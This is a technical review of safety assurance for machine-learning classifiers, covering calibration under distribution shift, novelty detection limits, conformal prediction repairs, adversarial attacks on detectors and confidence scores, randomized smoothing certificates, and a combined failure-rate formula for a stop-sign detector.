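Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors for image classifiers to measure how much the choice of data for tuning their thresholds matters. The tests covered nine threats, including blur, new classes and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data combined familiar images with examples of the threat the monitor would then face. Adding the eight other threats made the thresholds worse. If the testers did not know the threat in advance, they did at least as well with familiar images alone as with a collection of other threats. Makers therefore need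 a safety analysis that identifies the likely threats, rather than a generic library of defects.

### Confidence scores on degraded inputs

Most studies of shift report the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Testers sort N outputs into groups by confidence score and calculate

ECE = Σ (nₛ/N) × |accuracyₛ − average scoreₛ|

where nₛ is the number of outputs in group s. If every output scores 0.90 but only 80% are right, the ECE is 0.10.

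Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They applied 16 types of distortion, at five strengths each, to two collections of photographs, and also tested text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly distorted images, but its ECE rose significantly at higher strengths. Ensembles of ten networks did better on strongly distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not improve in the same way, so the benefit did not come from size alone.

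*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which larger models and larger training datasets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration under shift. But temperature scaling still has the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. The temperature was fitted on clear images, so it did not reflect how overconfident the model would be under cloud. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

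*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found the same problem in systems that locate objects in three dimensions for driving. On corrupted inputs, ordinary recalibration did little better than no recalibration. Methods that also accounted for how densely the training data covered similar inputs did consistently better. They also improved the calibration of object labels for a system trained in Boston and tested in Singapore.

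Confidence scores can also fail to show that anything has changed. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested scores on darkened or blurred camera images and under faults such as delays. These changes made the safety predictions much less accurate, yet scores derived from the predictor's own outputs reached an AUROC of at most 0.543. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Scores from a separate model of how the scene should develop did far better.

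A score that is too high can still be useful if it ranks the outputs correctly, because a stricter threshold will then remove the worst ones. But a shift in the data can also make the ranking worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared real abstention with an ideal ranking that discards every error first. The gap between the two widened as the shift grew, in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital system. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not close the gap.

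### When a video loses two-thirds of its frames

In the video-question study described earlier, Ortiz also tested the effect of removing evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same 300 questions with 15 to 18 frames from each video and then with only six. Its median stated confidence stayed at 0.9. The average probability it assigned to its chosen option, which Ortiz measured in separate runs, rose from 0.870 to 0.876.

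| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Answer rate at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Accepted-error rate at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz concludes that confidence did not track the available evidence. That is true of the scores, but the threshold still worked on average, since the system answered fewer questions and its accepted-error rate hardly changed. Many questions also need only one good frame, so losing two-thirds of the frames does not remove two-thirds of the useful information.

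The average hides a difference between types of question, though. On questions about when or why something happened, the system abstained more and became more accurate when it answered. On questions about what is visible in the scene, it answered 81 of 100 in both conditions, but its errors rose from 6 to 11. These counts are small and come from one older model, but they show why testers should report accepted errors separately for each type of task.

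### Predictions beyond the training conditions

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) used seven public datasets to test 12 ways of putting a 95% interval around a numerical prediction. The tests used physical changes rather than artificial distortions, which are easy to produce but may not resemble the changes that engineers worry about.

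For each dataset, Lawal and colleagues split the data into training and test sets in three ways. A random split involved no shift. A mild shift usually skewed the test data towards one end of a variable such as temperature, but kept some overlap with the training data. A severe shift put the test data beyond the training range or in a new regime. For example, the models learned from concrete up to 28 days old and then predicted the strength of older concrete. They tuned every method on the original data only, as a maker would have to before release.

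The table gives the average set coverage for five of the methods. The target was 95%.

| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Worst subgroup, mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Ensemble of networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
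| Weighted conformal prediction, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

None of the 11 methods that always gave an interval kept coverage near 95% under severe shift. The weighted method did better, averaging 88% coverage, by abstaining on 85% of the severely shifted cases. That average includes only the four datasets on which it gave any intervals.

The methods failed in different ways. The tree-based ones failed because a decision tree predicts the same value for everything beyond its last split. For buildings with more glass than any in the training data, two tree-based methods predicted an average heating need of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned for the most heavily glazed training buildings. The true average was 25.4, and the intervals from the tree-based methods contained the true value at most 4% of the time. Conformal prediction could not help because its correction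 was calculated from buildings on which the trees were accurate.

Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the training data, but how much depends on a setting that the old data cannot determine. On one ship-engine dataset, the default setting produced intervals that covered every test case but were twice as wide as the whole range of the answers. The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but not by enough. Rescaling them might help, though finding the right factor would probably require labels from the new conditions.

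More tuning on the original data did not solve the problem. Improvements on validation data also appeared on random splits and under mild shifts, but had almost no correlation (0.04) with results under severe shift. The benchmark is small, and three of its datasets come from simulators, so its exact percentages will not apply to other systems. Still, it shows that a good result on a random split is very weak evidence of how a model will perform beyond the training range.

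Calibration data can also differ from operating data when no shift is apparent. Lawal and colleagues used a dataset with repeated readings from the same jet engines. When they calibrated with readings from engines that the model had already trained on, set coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, although the narrower intervals looked more precise. All data from one engine, car or patient should therefore go into either the training set or the calibration set.

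### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A novelty score measures whether an input is unfamiliar, but the safety argument depends on whether the output is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with a brightness test. An image classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as the images became brighter. There is no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar. Flagging every image at the first level of brightening would reject about four right answers for every wrong one.

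Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They combined 27 collections of unfamiliar images with two types of network, for 54 scenarios. A third of these involved new classes, another third blur and similar changes, and the rest deliberate attacks. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those.

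On the new-class tests, the median detection rate (recall) was below 0.93, so in most of these tests more than 7% of the network's errors went unflagged. The detection rate was even lower for blur, brightness and attacks. All the missed errors were on familiar images, which a perfect novelty detector accepts by definition.

That rate depends heavily on how common new classes are. Suppose a network gets 7% of familiar images wrong and every new-class image wrong. If a test contains equal numbers of familiar and new-class images, a perfect novelty detector catches 1/(1 + 0.07), or 93%, of the errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images in use show a new class, the network makes 100 errors on those and 693 on the rest, so the same detector catches 100 of 793, or 13%. A maker's report that gives only the balanced test result could therefore greatly overstate the share of errors the detector will catch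 in use.

Rankings of real detectors also changed with the goal. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that those best at detecting novelty were not reliably the best at catching errors. Distance from the training data can be a weak sign of error even when the data have not shifted. In Gogulapati's test on familiar photographs, entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for a distance score.

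Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *SHIFT-JEV* with language models that choose from a fixed list of answers. They first included distance from familiar text in their error score, then removed it. Distance indicated errors on some tasks, but the models could do well on easy questions that looked unfamiliar, and could be wrong with high confidence on knowledge questions that looked much like the familiar ones.

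### Why a classifier can miss a new class

Even novel inputs can be hard to detect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can separate cats from vehicles without learning the features that separate cats from dogs, so its internal features for the dogs overlapped with those for the cats.

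A better distance formula cannot recover information that the features don't contain. To measure this limit, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups in difficult tests.

Scores based on class probabilities measure uncertainty about which known class is right, and that uncertainty can be low even for an object from no known class. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on a large photograph collection and set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With class-probability scores, these thresholds also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images. The scores also make some familiar images look unfamiliar because those images show several objects and have more than one correct label.

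The usual remedies have limits:

- **Ensembles.** Disagreement between copies of a network shrinks as the familiar training data grow, because the copies converge on the same answers. New classes do not become any less likely.
- **An extra "other" class.** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but struggled with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.
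- **Training for low confidence on outliers.** This improved the detection of many new classes but cut accuracy on distorted images of known classes by more than 10%.
- **Larger models.** These did better, but even a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data left more than 5% error that no detector using its features could remove.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has theoretical limits. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in some settings, an algorithm trained only on familiar data cannot approach the best possible detector, however much data it gets. For instance, if unfamiliar inputs can look the same as familiar ones, no rule can separate them, and the training data do not show where unfamiliar inputs will fall.

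But Fang and colleagues also found that some of the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turned several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability, so that the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case instead of one amount having to be enough for all cases.

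Novelty detectors are therefore most likely to work well when the likely changes are known, the model's features capture those changes, and the makers have tested the detectors on real examples of them. Broad pre-training makes it more likely that the features capture the changes. A detector for a blocked camera or a failed sensor may meet all three conditions, but a detector for "anything unusual" does not.

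### Changed class frequencies

A change in class frequencies can make a calibrated score wrong without changing the appearance of any image. Suppose half of the calibration images contain a stop sign, and a calibrated detector gives one image a 0.90 chance of containing a sign. The odds are 9 to 1. In use, only 5% of images contain a sign, but signs and backgrounds look the same as before. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the odds by

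(0.05/0.50) / (0.95/0.50) = 1/19

The new odds are 9 to 19, so the right score is 0.32.

Nothing about this image reveals the change, but a count of many outputs can. Say the detector reports a sign in 95% of images that contain one and in 2% of those that don't. It will report signs in 48.5% of the calibration images but only 6.65% of the images in use. Engineers can work backwards from that number to the true share of images with signs:

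(0.0665 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.05

They can then correct the scores without any new labels.

This works only if each class still looks the same. Suppose half the images still contain a sign, but fog makes the detector report only 60% of them. It will now report signs in 31% of all images, and the formula will wrongly put the share with signs at 31% too. Engineers can tell from the count that something changed, but they need labels or other evidence to find out what.

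Saeed and colleagues tested a count of this kind on groups of 50 decisions. They set the alarm to go off in at most 5% of sequences without a shift. The count caught 95–99% of the changes in class frequency that detectors based on confidence or on the text missed. These changes were large, with some classes 10 or 100 times as common as others, so detecting smaller changes would probably require more data.

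### A changed relation between input and answer

The hardest change to notice is one in which the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs does not. Any signal that software computes from the input alone, such as a confidence score, a novelty score or ensemble disagreement, is some function s(x). If the inputs have the same distribution as before, so does s(x), even if every correct answer is now different.

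One dataset in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark comes close to this situation. A low-cost air-quality device stood next to an accurate reference instrument on a road in an Italian city from March 2004 to April 2005. The models learned to predict carbon monoxide from the device's readings before December and were then tested on the winter readings. For any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range, but the cold weather and ageing sensors had changed the relation between the readings and the carbon monoxide level.

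The methods that Lawal and colleagues tracked month by month had interval coverage of 93–97% on held-out data from before December. From December to March, coverage fell to 69–74% for the Gaussian process and 86–93% for a conformal method based on trees. The data from earlier months showed no sign of this drop. Only measurements from the reference instrument could show that the intervals had become unreliable.

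### Repairs to conformal prediction

A correctly calculated guarantee from calibration data can still fail when operating data change. Saeed and colleagues set thresholds to keep the accepted-error rate at or below 10%, with 90% confidence. Without shift, that would allow the rate to exceed 10% in about 3 of 27 tests. On shifted data, the rate exceeded 10% in 5–15 of 27 tests with thresholds on the highest class probability, and in 3–5 with a score that combined several signals and was trained partly on two other shifted datasets. It exceeded 10% in 9–14 tests when the system answered only if a conformal set contained a single option.

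Researchers have developed three main ways to adapt conformal prediction to distribution shift. Each drops the assumption that old and new cases are exchangeable and imposes a different requirement in its place.

**Reweighting** gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common such an input is in use than it was in calibration. The new input gets a weight too. The method then looks for a cutoff q such that calibration examples scoring at most q hold at least 1 − α of the total weight.

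If nine calibration images and one new image all have equal weight, the calibration images make up 90% of the total, just enough for 90% set coverage. If the new image has three times the weight of each calibration image, they make up only 9/12, or 75%. No finite cutoff then guarantees 90% coverage, so the method outputs every possible answer, which amounts to abstaining.

Engineers can estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The guarantee assumes that the weights are right, that the calibration data include every kind of input found in use, and that the relation between input and answer has not changed.

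Reweighting also makes the calibration sample effectively smaller. The *effective sample size* is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration images come from night driving, but 90% of images in use do. Each night image gets a weight of 9 and each day image a weight of 1/9, so the 100 images have an effective sample size of only about 12. In Lawal and colleagues' tests with mild shift, the method abstained on 76% of cases when the effective sample size was 7, but on at most 1% when it was above 120. Exact weights did not reduce the abstentions, so better weight estimates would not have solved the problem. Under severe shift, the method produced intervals for only 3% of the concrete cases, and a third of those intervals missed the right answer.

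**Bounds for non-exchangeable data** limit how much set coverage a shift can cost. Barber, Candès and two colleagues published the best-known version in 2023. The engineers choose weights in advance, typically higher for recent examples, and set coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration example i, and dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if example i and the new case were swapped. Suppose dᵢ is 0.02 for images from last month and 0.30 for images from last winter. Splitting the weight evenly between the two groups could lower coverage by up to 16 percentage points. Putting all the weight on last month's images would reduce the maximum loss to 2 points, but leave fewer examples to calibrate with.

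This bound applies to any kind of shift, including a change in how the answer depends on the input. However, engineers rarely know the dᵢ and generally can't measure them without labels from the new conditions. The bound is a good reason to favour recent data, but it seldom provides a number for a safety argument.

**Adaptive updating**, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the sets as correct answers arrive. If αₜ is the error rate that the method aims for at step t, the next one is

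αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if not. A miss lowers αₜ and makes later sets larger. Adding up these steps over T cases gives

average miss rate = α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at the end) / (γT)

The numerator stays bounded because the method outputs every answer whenever αₜ is below 0, and so cannot miss. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the long-run miss rate approaches α however the data change.

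The method needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. An electricity forecaster gets it the next day, but a car that misreads a road sign may never receive it.

A correct long-run average can also hide a bad period. Suppose a sign reader handles 100 signs a day for 100 days. It misses 8 a day on 95 ordinary days and 48 a day on 5 snowy ones. That makes 760 + 240 = 1,000 misses in 10,000 cases, which is the permitted 10%, although nearly half the sets were wrong on snowy days. The method also reacts slowly if γ is small. With γ = 0.005 and a target of 10%, lowering αₜ from 0.10 to 0.01 takes 20 misses in a row. It can later restore the average by making the sets larger than necessary on easy days, but this does not undo the harm from the earlier misses. Makers who use adaptive updating should report the worst day or week alongside the average.

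Another approach is to use unlabelled data to learn when to abstain. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a framework that uses labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled inputs from the new ones. The framework is designed to keep the error rate low in the new conditions and abstentions few in the old ones, however much the inputs have changed. The correct answer for any given input has to stay the same, and the system may have to abstain on most of the new inputs.

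### When the failure rate stops applying

A bound on the failure rate applies to a particular population of uses, so a change in the operating data can invalidate both the bound and the runtime signals. The kind of change determines how much of the old evidence is still valid.

If the mix of known conditions changes and nothing else does, the makers can recalculate the overall miss rate. The detector described earlier misses 0.001 of signs by day and 0.004 by night, so it just meets its target of 0.002 when 30% of encounters happen at night. If winter raises that share to 50%, the overall rate rises to 0.0025 and the detector no longer meets the target, even though no individual sign has become harder to read. The recalculation requires a separate bound on the miss rate for each condition, so the original test must include enough signs from both day and night.

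If only the class frequencies change, the detector still misses the same share of stop signs, because that share is calculated only from images with a sign. The share of wrong answers among all accepted outputs does change, so makers have to recalculate it.

If the new conditions were not tested, the old bound does not cover them. Suppose tests support a bound of 0.0015 on the silent-miss rate, and the target is 0.002. If the makers assume that every output in untested conditions is a silent miss, those conditions can make up at most about one encounter in 2,000 for the system to meet the target. If they can show that the silent-miss rate there is at most 4%, the limit rises to about 1.3% of encounters. In either case, they need evidence of how often the untested conditions occur.

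If the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, the old labels no longer show which outputs are right. The developers need a new labelled test for every condition the change affects.

A shift in operating data can also make both the detector and its monitor less reliable. Suppose a detector misses 4 signs in 1,000 in clear weather, and its monitor warns about 3 of them. In fog, the detector misses 20 in 1,000, and the monitor warns about 8. Misses without a warning have risen from 1 to 12. If a safety argument combined the fog miss rate with the monitor's clear-weather detection rate of 75%, the estimate would be only 5.

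## Checking the signals against deliberate attack

Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign can search for an image that the system gets wrong, then use it repeatedly. Natural shift changes how often each kind of input occurs, but an attacker picks inputs because the system fails on them. A failure rate or detection rate measured on sampled inputs therefore does not bound the risk from an attack.

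### Why ordinary test results do not apply

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's failure rate by weighting each error by how often its input occurs in normal operation. An error on an input that occurs once in a trillion cases therefore adds almost nothing to the rate. But an attacker who finds that input can present it on purpose, which raises its probability to 1.

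Suppose a sign detector misses 0.1% of ordinary signs, but for 95% of signs, some slight change to the image would make the detector miss the sign. Both figures can be true because those exact changes almost never happen by chance. Researchers call an input changed in this way an *adversarial example*, and it usually looks the same as the original to a person.

A monitor's detection rate has the same weakness. Even if the monitor catches 75% of natural misses, an attacker who can try images on both components will use only images that cause a miss the monitor doesn't catch. Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor with statistical guarantees, but those guarantees also apply only to the inputs expected in operation.

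### Confident errors and needless abstentions

Some attackers want a wrong answer with a high confidence score, so that no fallback starts. Others want the system to abstain on inputs it would have handled correctly, which denies service. For example, a car might keep stopping in traffic, or a hospital's reviewers might face thousands of flagged scans. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack of the second kind, which tries to make prediction sets as large as possible.

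A stricter threshold can make it harder for an attacker to cause confident errors, but it also makes it easier to force abstentions. Testers should therefore report both the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause a confident error and the share on which an attacker can force an abstention.

### Tests by attackers who knew the defence

An *attack detector* is a program designed to flag adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) retested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. One did not know the detector existed, one knew its type and training method, and one knew everything about it. All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker.

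One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. The most effective defence ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the outputs differed. It caught 95% of altered colour photographs from an attacker who didn't know about it, but one who did evaded it 98% of the time. Evading it required changes about five times larger, though they were still invisible.

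Keeping that detector's parameters secret did not help much. In the digit test, 90% of the images that fooled a separately trained copy also fooled the original detector. Novelty was also an unreliable sign of attack. A detector that measured how close an image's features were to those of the training data rated 80% of the altered photographs as more typical than the originals.

An attack can also ruin the confidence scores without changing any answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lowered the scores of right answers and raised those of wrong ones. Accuracy stayed the same, so a maker who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

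They tried this on a network designed to abstain. Without the attack, it answered 77.8% of images and got 0.67% of those answers wrong. Under attack, it got 8.29% wrong at the same answer rate. Its error rate over all images was 6.46%, so nearly all its errors were now among the answers it gave, and answering every image would have produced a lower error rate.

Ensembles resisted the attack better than single networks, but still poorly. The accepted-error rate, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from 7.0% to 43.7% for a single network and from 6.4% to 27.9% for an ensemble of five. *Adversarial training*, in which developers train a network on altered images, gave no significant protection. The attack is limited in practice because the attacker needs to know, or guess well, which answers are wrong. However, someone who only wants a bad loan approved with high confidence does not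 need to know this about other cases.

These networks are old, but recent work on prediction sets has found the same weakness. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) report that the set coverage of ordinary conformal prediction drops sharply after changes too small to see. They also found that adding random noise to each image made the sets much harder to break, even before they added any formal protection. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews several methods that try to restore coverage.

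### Why a strong attack detector is hard to build

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image and classifying it correctly are closely linked tasks, even though detection seems easier.

Suppose a sign reader with an attack detector is robust at distance e. This means that it reads the original image correctly, and that it either reads or flags every altered version within distance e. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never needs to flag anything and is robust at distance e/2:

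1. Run the system on the image received. If it gives an answer, return that answer.
2. If it flags the image, search all images within e/2 of the one received until one is not flagged. Return the system's answer for that image.

If the attacker moved the image by at most e/2, the search must succeed, because the original is in range and the system does not flag it. Any image the search finds is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from the original, so the system's answer for it must be right.

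The classifier is inefficient because the search would usually take far too long. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A claim to detect attacks at distance e should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly at e/2.

The reverse also holds. A system with a classifier that is robust at distance e/2 can flag any image that has a differently classified image within e/2 of it. This gives robust detection at distance e, but the system may also flag some unaltered images.

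Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published attack detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any then known. One paper's results implied 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9. By the theorem, that meant a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45 was possible, but the best known classifier managed only 30%. Either the developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough or their tests were too weak. Most had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and other researchers later broke several of these detectors.

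A reviewer can do the same check by halving the distance in a detection claim and comparing the result with what the best current classifiers achieve. A mismatch is a reason to demand stronger tests but does not prove the claim false. The theorem does not cover stickers and other patches, because the usual measure of patch size does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

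### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* provides a certificate for each input, which guarantees that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common class. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

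Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class, p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the software can use the simpler R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

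If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. An attack shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, a shift of size d reduces the top class's probability to Φ(2.326 − d/0.5). That is 0.91 for a shift of 0.5, 0.63 for a shift of 1 and 0.50 for a shift of 1.16, at which point another class could tie with it.

The software can't calculate p_A exactly, so it uses a lower bound from a sample of noisy copies. The table gives the resulting radius, rounded down, for σ = 0.5 at 99.9% confidence.

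| Noisy copies | Copies with the top class | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 1.14 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.90 |

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one large photograph with 100,000 copies. An answer without a radius takes fewer copies, but the software must abstain if the top two classes are too close to separate. In one test it abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can create such near-ties on purpose, even with a change smaller than the certified radius R, so the certificate protects against a changed answer but not against denial of service.

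Noise also makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet. A similar network without noise classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly.

| Size of change | Right and certified against that change | Right when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Newer systems do better by removing the noise with a second model and using a larger classifier, but the trade-off remains.

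A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If the network classifies a give-way sign as a stop sign in 99% of noisy copies, that wrong answer also gets a radius of 1.16.

The guarantee also covers only small L2 changes. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 brightness levels each, out of 255. A sticker that turns 1,000 greyscale pixels from white to black makes a change of size √1,000, or about 32, 27 times the certified radius in the example.

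### Prediction sets that withstand small changes

A *robust* prediction set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer even after the worst change to the image within a stated distance. For each possible answer, the software finds the lowest misfit score that answer could have on any image within that distance of the one received. It keeps the answer if that score is at or below the usual cutoff q. The original image is within that distance, so if its ordinary set contained the right answer, the robust set does too.

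In the earlier example, q was 0.60. An image with probabilities of 0.84 for "stop" and 0.11 for "give way" had misfit scores of 0.16 and 0.89, so its set contained only "stop". If an attacker can move any score by up to 0.30, the software has to keep every answer with a score of up to 0.90, which adds "give way" to the set.

Zargarbashi and colleagues use noise to limit the attacker's effect. Their software adds noise once to each image and aims for a higher coverage than it needs:

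target coverage = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + r/σ)

Average coverage then stays at or above 90% after a change of size r. Tests of the method used photographs from ten classes and σ = 0.5. The target coverages below follow from the formula.

| Size of change, r | Target coverage | Average number of labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 |
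| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 |

At 0.75 the sets contain every label, so they are useless. The small calibration sample is probably the cause. With about 205 images, it can support a target of at most 205/206, or 99.5%. A larger sample might give smaller sets, but the steady growth up to 0.50 has a different cause. At these sizes, a system that abstains unless the set has one label would abstain on many images even without an attack.

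*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids random noise by using networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. If the misfit score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the image, raising the cutoff from q to q + L × r is enough to allow for changes of up to r. This takes almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the method's sets averaged 111 labels for changes of up to 0.02, while an earlier noise-based method returned all 1,000. The newer method of Zargarbashi and colleagues averaged 14 labels for changes of up to 0.06, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

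Makers who find robust sets too large can keep ordinary ones and measure how much coverage an attack could remove. Massena and colleagues take a labelled sample and count the images whose right answer would stay in the set after any change of a given size. They then calculate a lower bound on coverage that holds for all sizes at once. The sample must be separate from the calibration data. Massena and colleagues found that an error on this point had made the guarantees in two earlier papers invalid.

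All these coverage guarantees still average over the original images. They account for an attacker choosing how to change an image, but not which image to attack. If 10% of prediction sets miss the right answer overall and the misses are concentrated at night, an attacker can get a higher miss rate by attacking only at night.

### How to state a security claim

"The monitor detects 98% of attacks" means little unless the makers state which attacks they tested. A usable claim has four parts:

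- **The attacker's access.** Does the attacker know the network, the monitor and the thresholds? Carlini and Wagner recommend testing against an attacker who knows the defence, because secrecy is weak protection.
- **The permitted change.** The claim should give a measure and a limit, such as an L2 change of at most 0.5 to the camera image, or a sticker that covers at most 5% of the sign.
- **The worst-case result.** This is the share of inputs on which any permitted change could cause a silent error, with a separate figure for forced abstentions. For an attack detector, the makers should also report false alarms on ordinary inputs.
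- **The defences outside the model.** These include limits on who can send images to the system, and independent sources such as a map.

Attack tests give a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, and certificates give an upper bound. Suppose testers take 1,000 images of stop signs. Their strongest attack causes silent misses on 40, and certificates rule out a silent miss on 930. The worst-case rate for this sample is between 4% and 7%, because a better attack might succeed on the 30 images that neither method settled. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence raises the upper limit to about 8.5%, plus a small allowance for certificates that are wrong. The claim should use this upper limit, since a failed attack does not show that every attack would fail.

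That is more than 40 times the stop-sign detector's target of 0.002, and the ImageNet results above are much further from it. For a target this strict, the safety argument has to rely mainly on defences outside the model, and their failure rates have to hold under attack too. In the earlier figures, the car's map lacked the sign in one of every 200 cases where the detector missed it. The safety argument can't reuse that rate, because an attacker can choose a junction where the map has no sign.

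The permitted change also has to match the access an attacker still has. If the makers secure the link between the camera and the computer, an attacker can no longer edit individual pixels but can still put a sticker on a sign. A certificate for small L2 changes then covers an attack that the secure link already prevents, so the makers need separate evidence about stickers.

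## Combining test results and runtime detection in one calculation

Kläs and colleagues use one calculation to account for test results, warnings from a runtime monitor, journeys outside the approved conditions, and errors in the test labels. A detector that misses slightly more than two stop signs in a thousand fails a target of 0.002 on test results alone, but it may meet the target if a monitor warns about some of the misses. Including journeys outside the approved conditions may cause a detector that passed the test to fail the target.

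### The formula

The calculation uses four quantities:

- f is the probability that the detector misses a stop sign within its operating conditions;
- o is the probability that an encounter with a stop sign falls outside those conditions;
- d is the detection rate, the share of misses within the conditions that the monitor catches;
- g is the share of encounters outside the conditions that the software recognises as outside.

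A silent miss can happen in two ways. The car can be within its operating conditions, with probability 1 − o, where the detector misses the sign with probability f and the monitor overlooks the miss with probability 1 − d. Or the car can be outside its conditions, with probability o, and the software fails to notice with probability 1 − g. Both cannot happen in the same encounter, so the law of total probability adds them:

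P = f(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − g)

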